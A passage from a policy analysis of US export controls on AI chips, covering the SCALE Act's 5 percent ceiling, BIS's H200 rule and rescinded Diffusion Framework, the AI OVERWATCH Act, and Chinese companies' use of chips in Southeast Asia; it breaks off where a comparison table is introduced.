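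"At scale" means sustained serial production that could meet at least 25 percent of the yearly demand for AI hardware among all entities of concern. If those entities wanted 2,000,000 chips a year, a chip model would need an output of 500,000 a year. In a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Moolenaar cites a Commerce official's estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in total in 2025 (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

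If no model qualifies, Commerce must review every application under a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption of denial. Under the 25 percent test, no model would qualify even if Chinese industry supplied the whole market with five models that each met 20 percent of demand.

The bill's definition of "indigenous production" excludes chips that Chinese companies design but have made abroad. Moolenaar's December 2025 letter, also from the House Select Committee on China (2025), cites findings by the analysis firm TechInsights that the critical components of Huawei's Ascend 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea. Such chips probably wouldn't raise the per-chip limit, but they would count toward the 5 percent ceiling once they were in China.

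The two limits cover different risks. A chip far better than anything China makes exceeds the per-chip limit even if China has almost no hardware. A million weak chips could each meet that limit and together exceed the ceiling.

When a Chinese factory starts making a better chip in volume, American companies may sell better chips too, but the factory's output also counts toward the 5 percent ceiling. If Chinese factories added 12 units in the invented example, the access total would reach 60, or 6 percent, and every American exporter would face a presumption of denial without having shipped anything.

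### Which American chips count

The adversary total includes chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad, but the American total leaves out chips that American companies have abroad. Many chips are left out, given the American share of foreign data centers that Richardson and colleagues found.

Suppose American companies have another 250 units in Ireland, Japan and Malaysia. Measuring the 52 adversary units against all 1,250 American units would give 4.2 percent, below the ceiling. Comparing only the hardware on each country's soil gives 4.4 percent. The bill counts adversary companies' chips abroad but not American companies' chips abroad, which gives 5.2 percent, the only result above the ceiling. One reason to leave out American chips abroad is that a foreign government could seize them or cut off their power. But the same is true of Chinese companies' chips in Malaysia, which the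 bill counts.

The phrase "intended for use within the United States" could shrink the American total further. It clearly excludes chips in a Texas warehouse awaiting export. If "use" happens where the customer is, the phrase also excludes chips that serve customers abroad. With 200 of the 1,000 American units serving foreign customers, the ceiling would fall from 50 units to 40, and the chips in China already fill that.

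American chips that Chinese companies rent may be counted in both the American and the adversary totals, but this hardly affects the percentage. Suppose Chinese companies rent 10 of the 1,000 American units. Before the shipment, the adversary total is then 58, which is 5.8 percent of 1,000. Taking the 10 units out of the American total gives 58 out of 990, or 5.9 percent. Counting the rentals as adversary hardware has a much larger effect, raising the share from 4.8 to 5.8 percent even though the rented chips have not left the country.

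The ceiling also moves with American investment. If US data centers added 200 units, it would rise to 60, and if they retired 200 old ones, it would fall to 40. China could therefore go over 5 percent in a year when its own hardware didn't change.

### When the total is already above 5 percent

China may well be over the ceiling already. The December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent, so the ceiling is about 3.75 percent of the world total. The countries of concern would have to be below that, including everything their companies own or rent elsewhere. That seems unlikely, since the Epoch AI study behind the letter's figure ranks China second after the United States.

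The outcome then depends on the meaning of "would cause". If the adversary total is 60 units, or 6 percent, and an applicant asks to ship 4 more, then on the most literal reading approval would not cause the total to exceed 5 percent, because it already does. The presumption of denial would then apply only to the application that first pushed the total over 5 percent, and not to any later one.

Commerce would more likely presume against any licence that left the total above 5 percent. Courts tend to avoid readings that defeat a law's purpose, and the bill's purpose is to stop adversaries from approaching parity. But if Commerce wanted to approve sales, it could cite the literal meaning. The sponsor's summary, from the House Select Committee on China, doesn't clarify the meaning because it also uses "would cause". Replacing the phrase with "if the total after approval would exceed 5 percent"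 would remove the ambiguity.

Small applications pose a similar problem. Suppose 48 units have been counted against a ceiling of 50, and five exporters each apply to ship one more. No single licence would break the ceiling, but all five would bring the total to 53. The bill refers to the approval of "such license", in the singular, so Commerce would have to keep a running tally of what it had already approved and compare that tally with an estimate. If the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 56 units, officials could defend either approving or refusing a licence, and the bill doesn't specify which end of the range to use.

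### The January 2026 rule limits shipments

BIS's January 2026 rule, which covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, also compares China with the United States. But it limits the flow of chips, capping shipments to China at half of American shipments of the same product. According to the Federal Register (2026), BIS wanted to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States, a motive close to that of the SCALE Act.

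An exporter can comply with the cap every year while China's stock grows quickly. In the example below, American buyers take 200 units of one product each year and Chinese buyers take 100. To keep the sums simple, nobody scraps anything, China makes no chips of its own and neither country buys any other product. (These figures are invented too.)

| End of year | Shipped to US buyers since launch | Shipped to China since launch | US stock | China's stock | China as a share of the US | SCALE ceiling |
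|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 50 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 1,200 | 140 | 12% | 60 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 1,400 | 240 | 17% | 70 |
| 3 | 600 | 300 | 1,600 | 340 | 21% | 80 |

Shipments are at exactly half the American figure throughout, as the rule allows. By the third year China has more than four times what the SCALE ceiling would permit, and if this went on, its share would keep rising toward 50 percent. In practice the share would rise more slowly, because American buyers also take newer chips that the rule doesn't cover. But the allowance is based on every unit shipped to American buyers since launch, including scrapped ones, so it never shrinks.

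The flow cap is stricter than a stock limit for a chip made only for the Chinese market. The allowance is half of a chip's American sales, and this chip has none, so its allowance is zero.

BIS attached other conditions to the rule. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries, including companies headquartered there.

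The SCALE Act would write several of these conditions into law, including a version of the 50 percent cap. BIS's cap covers only shipments to China and Macau, while the Act's would cover exports to any entity of concern, including sales to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

Under the bill, an exporter would need a product that Chinese factories had nearly matched, that American customers had bought in large numbers, and that fell under the 5 percent ceiling. Few products would qualify, and most of them would probably be several years old.

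### What companies have sold under the rule

In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) reports that the 50 percent cap would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026. Licences have covered close to that number, but far fewer have been delivered.

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence records on 19 November 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips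 for China* (2026) reports that BIS granted the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". BIS may have been approving up to the cap, though the records combine products that each have their own allowance.

H200 deliveries to China began late. A Commerce official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In mid-July, Li (2026) still described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

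*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. It put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. An Access count would include those chips wherever they went, but the bill's Location count would include them only if they went to Hong Kong, Macau or another country of concern.

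Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would be 80,000 chips, about 9 percent of the number BIS approved.

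This record shows a gap in the SCALE Act, which does not clearly say when Commerce should count a chip. If Commerce counted chips when it approved a licence, the adversary total could include some 800,000 that had never left the factory, and Commerce would presume that other applications should be denied because of them. If it counted chips only on delivery, it could approve far more than the ceiling allows before the total rose. The bill refers to what "approval" would cause, which suggests counting at approval. Commerce could limit the resulting overcount by giving licences short expiry dates and removing unused amounts from the total.

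### The argument from parity

Moolenaar's original proposal did not limit totals. In his July 2025 letter opposing the sale of Nvidia's H20 to China, he argued that Commerce should compare the chip with what China could make at a relevant scale instead of with the best American chips. He wanted a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above Chinese capability, which became the bill's 110 percent limit.

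Five weeks later, in the August letter from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar proposed capping China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of the American total. He warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He reasoned that a country's AI capabilities depend on its combined computing power, and a per-chip limit doesn't restrict how many chips it buys. With enough chips just below the limit, China could get the capacity that the limit was meant to deny it.

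Moolenaar made the same point in his December letter objecting to the H200 decision. He wrote that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's NVL72 on a single-server benchmark only by using more than five times as many chips. He called total computing power, which per-chip comparisons don't measure, the "single most decisive factor" in advanced AI development.

The bill sets the cap at 5 percent instead of 10, and it tightens the limit further by also counting chips abroad that Chinese customers can use remotely. In the invented example, a 10 percent cap on hardware in China would leave room for 60 more units, while the bill would leave room for 2. Moolenaar's August letter had also presented cloud rentals as a safer way to keep Chinese customers on American technology. Under the bill, those rentals count toward the same cap as exports.

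Neither the bill nor the sponsor's summary explains why the ceiling is 5 percent. Preventing parity doesn't require a ceiling that low, since a country with 20 percent of the American total would still be far from parity. One possible reason is that China could concentrate its chips. If ten American companies had 100 units each and China put its permitted 50 into one laboratory, that laboratory would have half as much hardware as each American company. Another possible reason is that a low ceiling leaves a margin for chips that officials fail to find. Both reasons support a ceiling well below parity, but not 5 percent in particular.

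### Lost sales and Chinese chipmaking

The main objection comes from supporters of the H200 policy. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that the United States does better when Chinese AI runs on American chips. In Khawam's account of this view, strict controls cost American companies revenue and helped the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon gain market share, while sales preserve American leverage. The US Treasury also collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips.

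The lost revenue is substantial. Nvidia's $2.4 billion came from a single quarter, and Khawam estimates that a separate bill would close a market worth tens of billions of dollars to future American chips. In the August letter, Moolenaar replies that chip sales come at the expense of other American companies, because better chips help Chinese developers and cloud providers compete with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. That doesn't compensate Nvidia, but it means that Nvidia's loss is not the same as a loss to the whole American industry.

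Moolenaar also accepts part of the objection. In July 2025 he said that tying the limit to Chinese capability would let US companies "retain market share", according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). The bill makes it US policy to hold back Chinese chipmaking by "crowding out" Chinese products with American ones.

How much a ceiling would encourage Chinese chipmaking depends on whether Chinese factories have spare capacity. Moolenaar argued in his July letter that they didn't. If a factory already sells everything it can make, blocking an American shipment leaves the buyer with fewer chips and gives the factory no extra sales. Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger similarly told Congress that China's central bottleneck was its inability to produce advanced chips at scale. He also said H200 sales would "supercharge"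 China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

The Chinese government's behaviour also weakens the objection. Khawam describes how it told companies not to buy H20s, had them pause H200 orders, and reportedly required them to buy domestic chips alongside imports. It will probably keep protecting its chipmakers whatever the United States sells. In January, the vice chairman of China's semiconductor association told state media that imports would not weaken the country's determination to innovate independently. The shortage of factory capacity may not last, however, because a guaranteed home market makes new factories easier to finance. The objection therefore becomes stronger the longer a ceiling stays in place.

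Another problem with the SCALE Act's ceiling is that it includes China's own production. As Chinese factories expand, their output will use up the 5 percent and American companies will have to leave the market, just when Chinese buyers have a real alternative. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of crowding out Chinese chips, which would require large American sales. The bill can pursue both that aim and a limit on China's total only while the total stays small.

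Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, would ban all AI chip exports to China. He argues that the January rule showed no policy could permit chip sales to China, be enforceable and still protect national security. A total ban would make a sales ceiling unnecessary, though the government might still want the count to detect smuggling and track rentals.

### Where the bill stands

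The House referred the SCALE Act to its Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees on 15 April 2026. PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *SCALE Act*, still listed the bill at the committee stage in August. If it became law, Commerce would have 180 days to publish the metrics and a year to set the per-chip limit. The 5 percent ceiling has no start date of its own, but Commerce couldn't apply it before the metrics existed.

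Congress has focused on other chip measures. In July, Chow (2026) reported a move to add three of them to the annual defence bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a set of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The text of the defence bill came out five days later. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, require businesses to track their chips, and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. McGuire told them that the legislation would also ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access. Their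 report mentions no ceiling on China's total. If the SCALE Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Moolenaar or another member would have to reintroduce it.

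## The AI Diffusion Framework: limits by country of installation

In January 2025, fifteen months before Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set limits on AI chips based on the country where they would be installed. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is the most developed Location count yet written into US rules, although BIS never enforced it. The framework set numerical limits for third countries such as India, Malaysia and Switzerland, but none for China, because exports there already faced a presumption of denial regardless of quantity.

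BIS worried that chips sent to those countries might end up in China, since Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It also worried that a large enough cluster there could train one of the most advanced AI models, and that someone could then steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The framework therefore required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions.

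### Three groups of countries

- **Allied group:** the United States and 18 others. Twelve are in Europe (the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Italy), and the rest are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company both located and headquartered in this group could generally buy chips without a licence after signing a certification.
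- **Arms-embargoed group:** Country Group D:5 and Macau. The presumption of denial stayed in place, including for companies headquartered there that wanted chips elsewhere.
- **Middle group:** every other country.

Each middle-group country had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H100, this comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

With cooling and networking, that many H100s would draw about 70 megawatts, so they could all fit in one large data center. India and Malta had the same allocation. BIS would presume approval for licence applications up to the allocation and apply a policy of denial beyond it. If a government gave assurances that it would protect the chips, BIS could raise that country's allocation by up to 100 percent.

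A country could receive more chips than its allocation, because buyers had other routes. These included an exemption for small orders and a route for trusted companies, which BIS called "validated end users" and approved in advance after checking their security and ties to China. A company with national validated end user status could build up to a set amount in one country and apply separately for each further country. BIS set these amounts about a year behind the size of the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

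| Limit | TPP | H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same, with full government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Company with national status, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Company with national status, per country, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 |
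| Company with national status, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

Chips under national status did not count towards the country allocation, and several companies with that status could operate in one country. If two of them had reached their 2027 limits in Malaysia, the country could have had about 690,000 H100s, nearly fourteen times its allocation.

Small orders probably didn't count against a country's allocation either. BIS planned to track each allocation by adding up the chips it had licensed, and small orders needed no licence. Thirty buyers each ordering the maximum in a single year would have brought in about 51,000 H100s, more than the country's allocation for three years. BIS treated the ultimate parent as the buyer, so a company could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. It also excluded sales through distributors, and sales to buyers headquartered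 in the arms-embargoed group, from the exemption.

### Limits on where a trusted company could build

A company headquartered in the allied group could apply for universal status, which let it build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group. The limits here were shares of the company's own computing power, measured in TPP:

- no more than 25 percent outside the allied group
- no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group
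- for US companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

A US company that owned 1,000,000 H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and the other allied countries combined. It could put up to 250,000 (25 percent) in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four middle-group countries to reach that limit. The 70,000 is still more than a middle-group country's whole allocation.

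These shares applied to chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. A laboratory that rented all its computing power would have had no chips to count, and the chips it used would have counted in the cloud provider's shares instead. The framework therefore assigned chips to companies by ownership and to countries by location, regardless of who was using them.

### How a chip counted, and what happened when it moved

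Suppose a Malaysian company ordered 10,000 H100s under an ordinary licence. The exporter would have to submit a firm purchase order, use a separate application for each country, and state the total TPP, here 158,320,000. If the Bureau of Industry and Security approved the licence, it would add that figure to Malaysia's running total, using up 20 percent of the country's allocation. Chips exported before 2025 didn't count toward a country's total.

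BIS described the allocation as an "installed base", which is a stock, but it totalled the chips it had licensed, so a chip could count before it was shipped. Licences generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. If BIS subtracted unused approvals when they expired, the shorter term would have kept them from taking up the allocation indefinitely, but the rule didn't specify whether BIS would subtract them.

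Chips stopped counting toward a country's total after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". If the Malaysian company moved its 10,000 H100s to Thailand, Malaysia would have room under its limit for 10,000 more. The move would be a reexport and need a new licence, and the chips would then count toward Thailand's total. A resale inside Malaysia would also need a licence, so the chips would presumably go back into Malaysia's total. But if smugglers took 1,000 chips to China and the owner reported them lost, Malaysia would have room for 1,000 replacements, and no country's total would include the chips in China.

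Trusted companies had further duties. A company with universal status had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries. An applicant for national status had to explain how it would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

The count depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its chips were installed. An Indian company's data center in France was in the allied group by location and the middle group by headquarters, and the rule's text placed it under both licensing policies. France had no allocation to use up, and BIS did not explain whether such chips would count against India's allocation.

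### Remote users

The main restriction on companies that rented out chips over a network covered training the most advanced models. A trusted company needed permission from BIS to rent a customer headquartered outside the allied group infrastructure for training a controlled model. Allied companies that bought chips without a licence had to certify that they would follow much the same rule. A model was controlled if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations and its developer kept the weights private, though BIS excluded models weaker than the best model with published weights.

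That threshold allowed large training runs. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a Beijing laboratory could have rented that many for nine months and stayed below the threshold. A laboratory that planned to publish its model's weights might have escaped the restriction, although the cloud provider would have had to trust that plan before training began.

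BIS expressly allowed customers to rent infrastructure for running finished models and to use models through an online interface. It would restrict these uses abroad only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. Trusted companies had to keep their chips from supporting military and intelligence bodies from countries in the arms-embargoed group. Otherwise, the training restriction treated a commercial customer from China like one from India. BIS could attach conditions on tenants to ordinary data center licences, but the framework did not cap the total that those data centers could rent to Chinese companies.

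### Why count by location?

Each chip is in only one country at a time, so country totals can be added without counting the same chip twice. Double counting is much harder to avoid in totals based on remote access when customers share chips. Chips also pass through customs, take up floor space and draw power, so country totals need simpler evidence, as with the first half of the SCALE Act's definition.

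Location also determines which government can physically reach the chip. The host state can use its jurisdiction to inspect a data center, cut off its power or seize its contents. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently took the risk of seizure seriously, because it required trusted companies to have procedures to prevent it. The Bureau also made national status depend on an arrangement with the host government, and could revoke that status if either side ended the arrangement. The argument is strongest in a crisis, when Beijing could take over a data center in Shanghai regardless of who owned it, but a Chinese laboratory renting chips in Johor would depend on Malaysia and the provider to keep its access.

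The third argument is that the United States can't recall exported chips. If a buyer broke the framework's conditions, BIS could withdraw the buyer's trusted status, refuse later licences or impose penalties. But the chips would stay where they were and keep working, whereas a cloud provider can end a customer's access the same day.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because whatever the customer has already made with the chips is just as hard to recall. A laboratory can train a model on a rented cluster, download the weights and leave. BIS itself justified controls on model weights on the grounds that they can be copied and sent anywhere instantly.

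BIS also justified its focus on "physical locations" by noting that people around the world could still use even the most advanced models through applications and online interfaces. Counting everyone with remote access might have brought ordinary software customers into the system. An Access count limited to rented hardware would avoid most of that problem, so BIS's reason is more an argument against a broad Access count than against counting access at all.

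### The Chinese tenant

The framework's main weakness is how it counts leased chips. If the Malaysian company leases its 10,000 H100s to a Beijing laboratory, the chips still use up 20 percent of Malaysia's allocation, which leaves less room for Malaysian companies that want their own chips. The leased chips don't count against any limit for China, because China had none and they are not installed there.

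Chinese companies were a real source of demand. IAPS cites a figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents for possible Chinese rentals, more than thirteen times a country allocation. A chip count by country would assign that hardware to the countries that hosted it.

The framework limited Chinese tenants indirectly. Allocations and company shares restrained the supply of chips they could rent in the middle group of countries, but these limits were high, and the allocations did not apply to allied countries. The ban on training controlled models covered the use that worried BIS most, though a tenant could still do valuable work below the training threshold.

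The US government later treated this as a gap that needed its own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim of the November 2026 rule as preventing companies from circumventing restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

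### Objections from industry and partner governments

According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US partners and allies protested the framework's impact. The Trump administration largely sided with the critics. The research company Kharon reported that BIS cited "burdensome" requirements when it abandoned the rule.

The framework's requirements were burdensome for companies. A trusted company had to report its chips facility by facility twice a year, vet its staff and pay an outside assessor to certify its security annually. Its data centers needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and their server cores could have no windows. Applicants for national status had to list their current and potential customers.

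BIS had answered some of this criticism in advance. It expected only 800 additional filings, gave companies four months before they had to comply, and published three years of allocations so they could plan. It also pointed to routes that needed no individual licence. The estimate of 800 is a weak answer because it counts only paperwork and omits the cost of guards, assessors and rebuilt facilities.

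The list of allies was an obvious source of friction with partner governments. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so Poland and Portugal were limited to allocations while Germany and Spain were not. BIS's stated criteria were whether a government had measures against diversion and whether its companies would use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. BIS offered countries off the list larger allocations in return for assurances, and national status for their companies. These offers could have met most countries' demand for chips for several years, but the complaint about status would have remained because governments in the middle group still had to negotiate for what allies received automatically.

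The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted American leadership in AI. BIS under Biden argued that this required keeping the largest clusters in low-risk countries, but Commerce under Trump called that policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", as quoted in the US Government Accountability Office decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

### Eighteen months on the books

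On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters were due to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it. Exporters therefore never had to work within the allocations.

The text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, however. Commerce told GAO that its announcement had only begun the process of rescinding the framework. GAO agreed that the framework was still legally in effect, but concluded in May 2026 that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

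BIS sent a final rule to replace the framework to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier official notice had described the plan as rescinding parts of the framework and replacing it with something "more streamlined".

BIS formally rescinded most of the framework on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced the new controls on remote access. Morrison Foerster notes that two parts remain. One is a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store chips. The other extends US jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with US technology, wherever they are being sent.

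### The AI OVERWATCH Act's majority condition

A U.S. Senate bill would revive part of the framework's idea of keeping American companies' chips mostly in the United States. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would exempt "trusted United States persons" from certain licence requirements when they send chips to their own operations abroad, provided the chips do not go to Hong Kong, Macau or a D:5 country and the company or its subsidiary keeps ownership and control of them.

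In return, the company could not "transfer or install a majority" of its covered processing power outside the United States. This is nearly the same as the framework's 50 percent limit for US companies, but the bill has no equivalent of the 25 and 7 percent limits. For the company with 1,000,000 H100s, the difference is large:

| Most the company could install | Diffusion Framework | AI OVERWATCH Act |
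|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Outside the United States and the other 18 allied countries | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| In Malaysia alone | 70,000 | 500,000 |

The bill would therefore protect the American share of a company's hardware without spreading the rest among other countries. One host government could end up with jurisdiction over half of the company's hardware, a risk that per-country limits reduce.

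The majority condition also does not restrict who uses the chips. If the company rented all 500,000 Malaysian chips to Chinese customers, its share at home would still be 50 percent. Other parts of the U.S. Senate bill might prevent such a rental. Commerce would have to set standards for checking customers and for stopping "illicit" access, and a long exclusive lease might mean that the company no longer had "control". But the bill does not define illicit access, so the result would depend on whether other rules prohibited the rental.

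The bill also uses a Location count in its licensing test. Before approving a licence for a Chinese company, BIS would have to certify that the export would not harm the American advantage in "total nationally installed processing power capacity". Sending 10,000 chips to the company's data center in Malaysia would not change China's installed capacity.

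## Chinese companies' chips outside China

Press investigations in 2025 and 2026 described three arrangements in Southeast Asia that a Location count for China would miss. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, uses Nvidia chips that an Indonesian telecoms company bought. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, arranged to use a much larger cluster in Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of chips and reportedly ran some of them for Alibaba. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed broke the law, amid suspicions that it sent other chips to China.

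### INF Tech in Jakarta

The Indonesian chips passed through two companies before INF Tech used them. Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, bought them from Nvidia and sold 32 server racks to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Each rack holds 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and H200, for a total of 2,304 chips. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 by Nvidia's published 8-bit speeds, so the whole cluster is equivalent to about 5,800 H100s.

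INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. It uses chips that a company in Jakarta operates, and lawyers consider this arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* says that the sale to Indosat took place in mid-2024 and that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer, so Indosat was not renting out spare capacity. A Location count would show Indonesia gaining 5,800 H100-equivalents, but the demand for them came from Shanghai.

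### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance's arrangement is about sixteen times as large. On 12 March 2026, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 chips and probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance planned to use them for research outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide.

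That is about 91,000 H100-equivalents for one customer. The Diffusion Framework would have allocated Malaysia 49,900 for three years, although Aolani might have been able to use one of the framework's other routes.

Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster and Aivres would supply it. Nvidia held that ByteDance could lawfully use such a cluster if the companies building it had complied with US export controls. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

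It isn't clear who is paying for the Malaysian cluster. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, so it was planning to grow about 25-fold. If ByteDance financed the purchase, ByteDance would be close to an owner even though Aolani held the title. An Access count is the same either way, which is an advantage over counting by ownership.

In October, Aolani signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia, on top of about 80 megawatts it had committed to in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). The 80 megawatts is about what 500 Blackwell racks would need, at roughly 130 kilowatts each plus cooling. The letters of intent do not show that any chips have been installed, and Aolani described the customers for the new capacity only as global cloud companies, AI companies and local users.

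### Megaspeed in Singapore and Malaysia

Part of Megaspeed's business looks like Aolani's. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL. The New York Times reported that arrangement, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

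The investigations concern whether Megaspeed also sent chips to China. US inspectors visited its Malaysian data center in late 2024 and reportedly found servers still sealed in crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion*. A year later, Bloomberg found that the company had imported far more hardware than appeared to be running in its known data centers, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

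The crates are weak evidence, since a new data center may receive servers before it is ready to install them. The gap between imports and use is stronger evidence, though it could also mean that Megaspeed had data centers Bloomberg didn't know about. Neither shows that a particular chip reached China.

The size of the alleged diversion is also uncertain. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion of orders for Chinese companies, and a Politico report of accusations that Megaspeed arranged to funnel hundreds of thousands of processors into China. At the price Indosat paid, about $43,000 a chip including the rest of the server, $4 billion would buy about 92,000 chips and $12 billion about 276,000. The accusation therefore fits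 the orders better than the purchases. But some of the chips ordered for Chinese companies may have been meant for rental in Malaysia rather than delivery to China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to Thairath Online, and in November 2026 it announced an internal investigation.

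On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume against granting one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim to have proved any, and it found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Another of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

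The listing may make Speedmatrix's existing chips harder to use, though it doesn't take them away. Malaysia's investment agency advised data centers not to lease space to the listed companies, and by 3 December the operator DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix, as reported in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). If a data center switches off a tenant's servers, any Access count based on use will no longer include the chips in them, even though those chips are still in Malaysia.

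### How each arrangement counts

The table also includes one case from inside China for contrast. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026).

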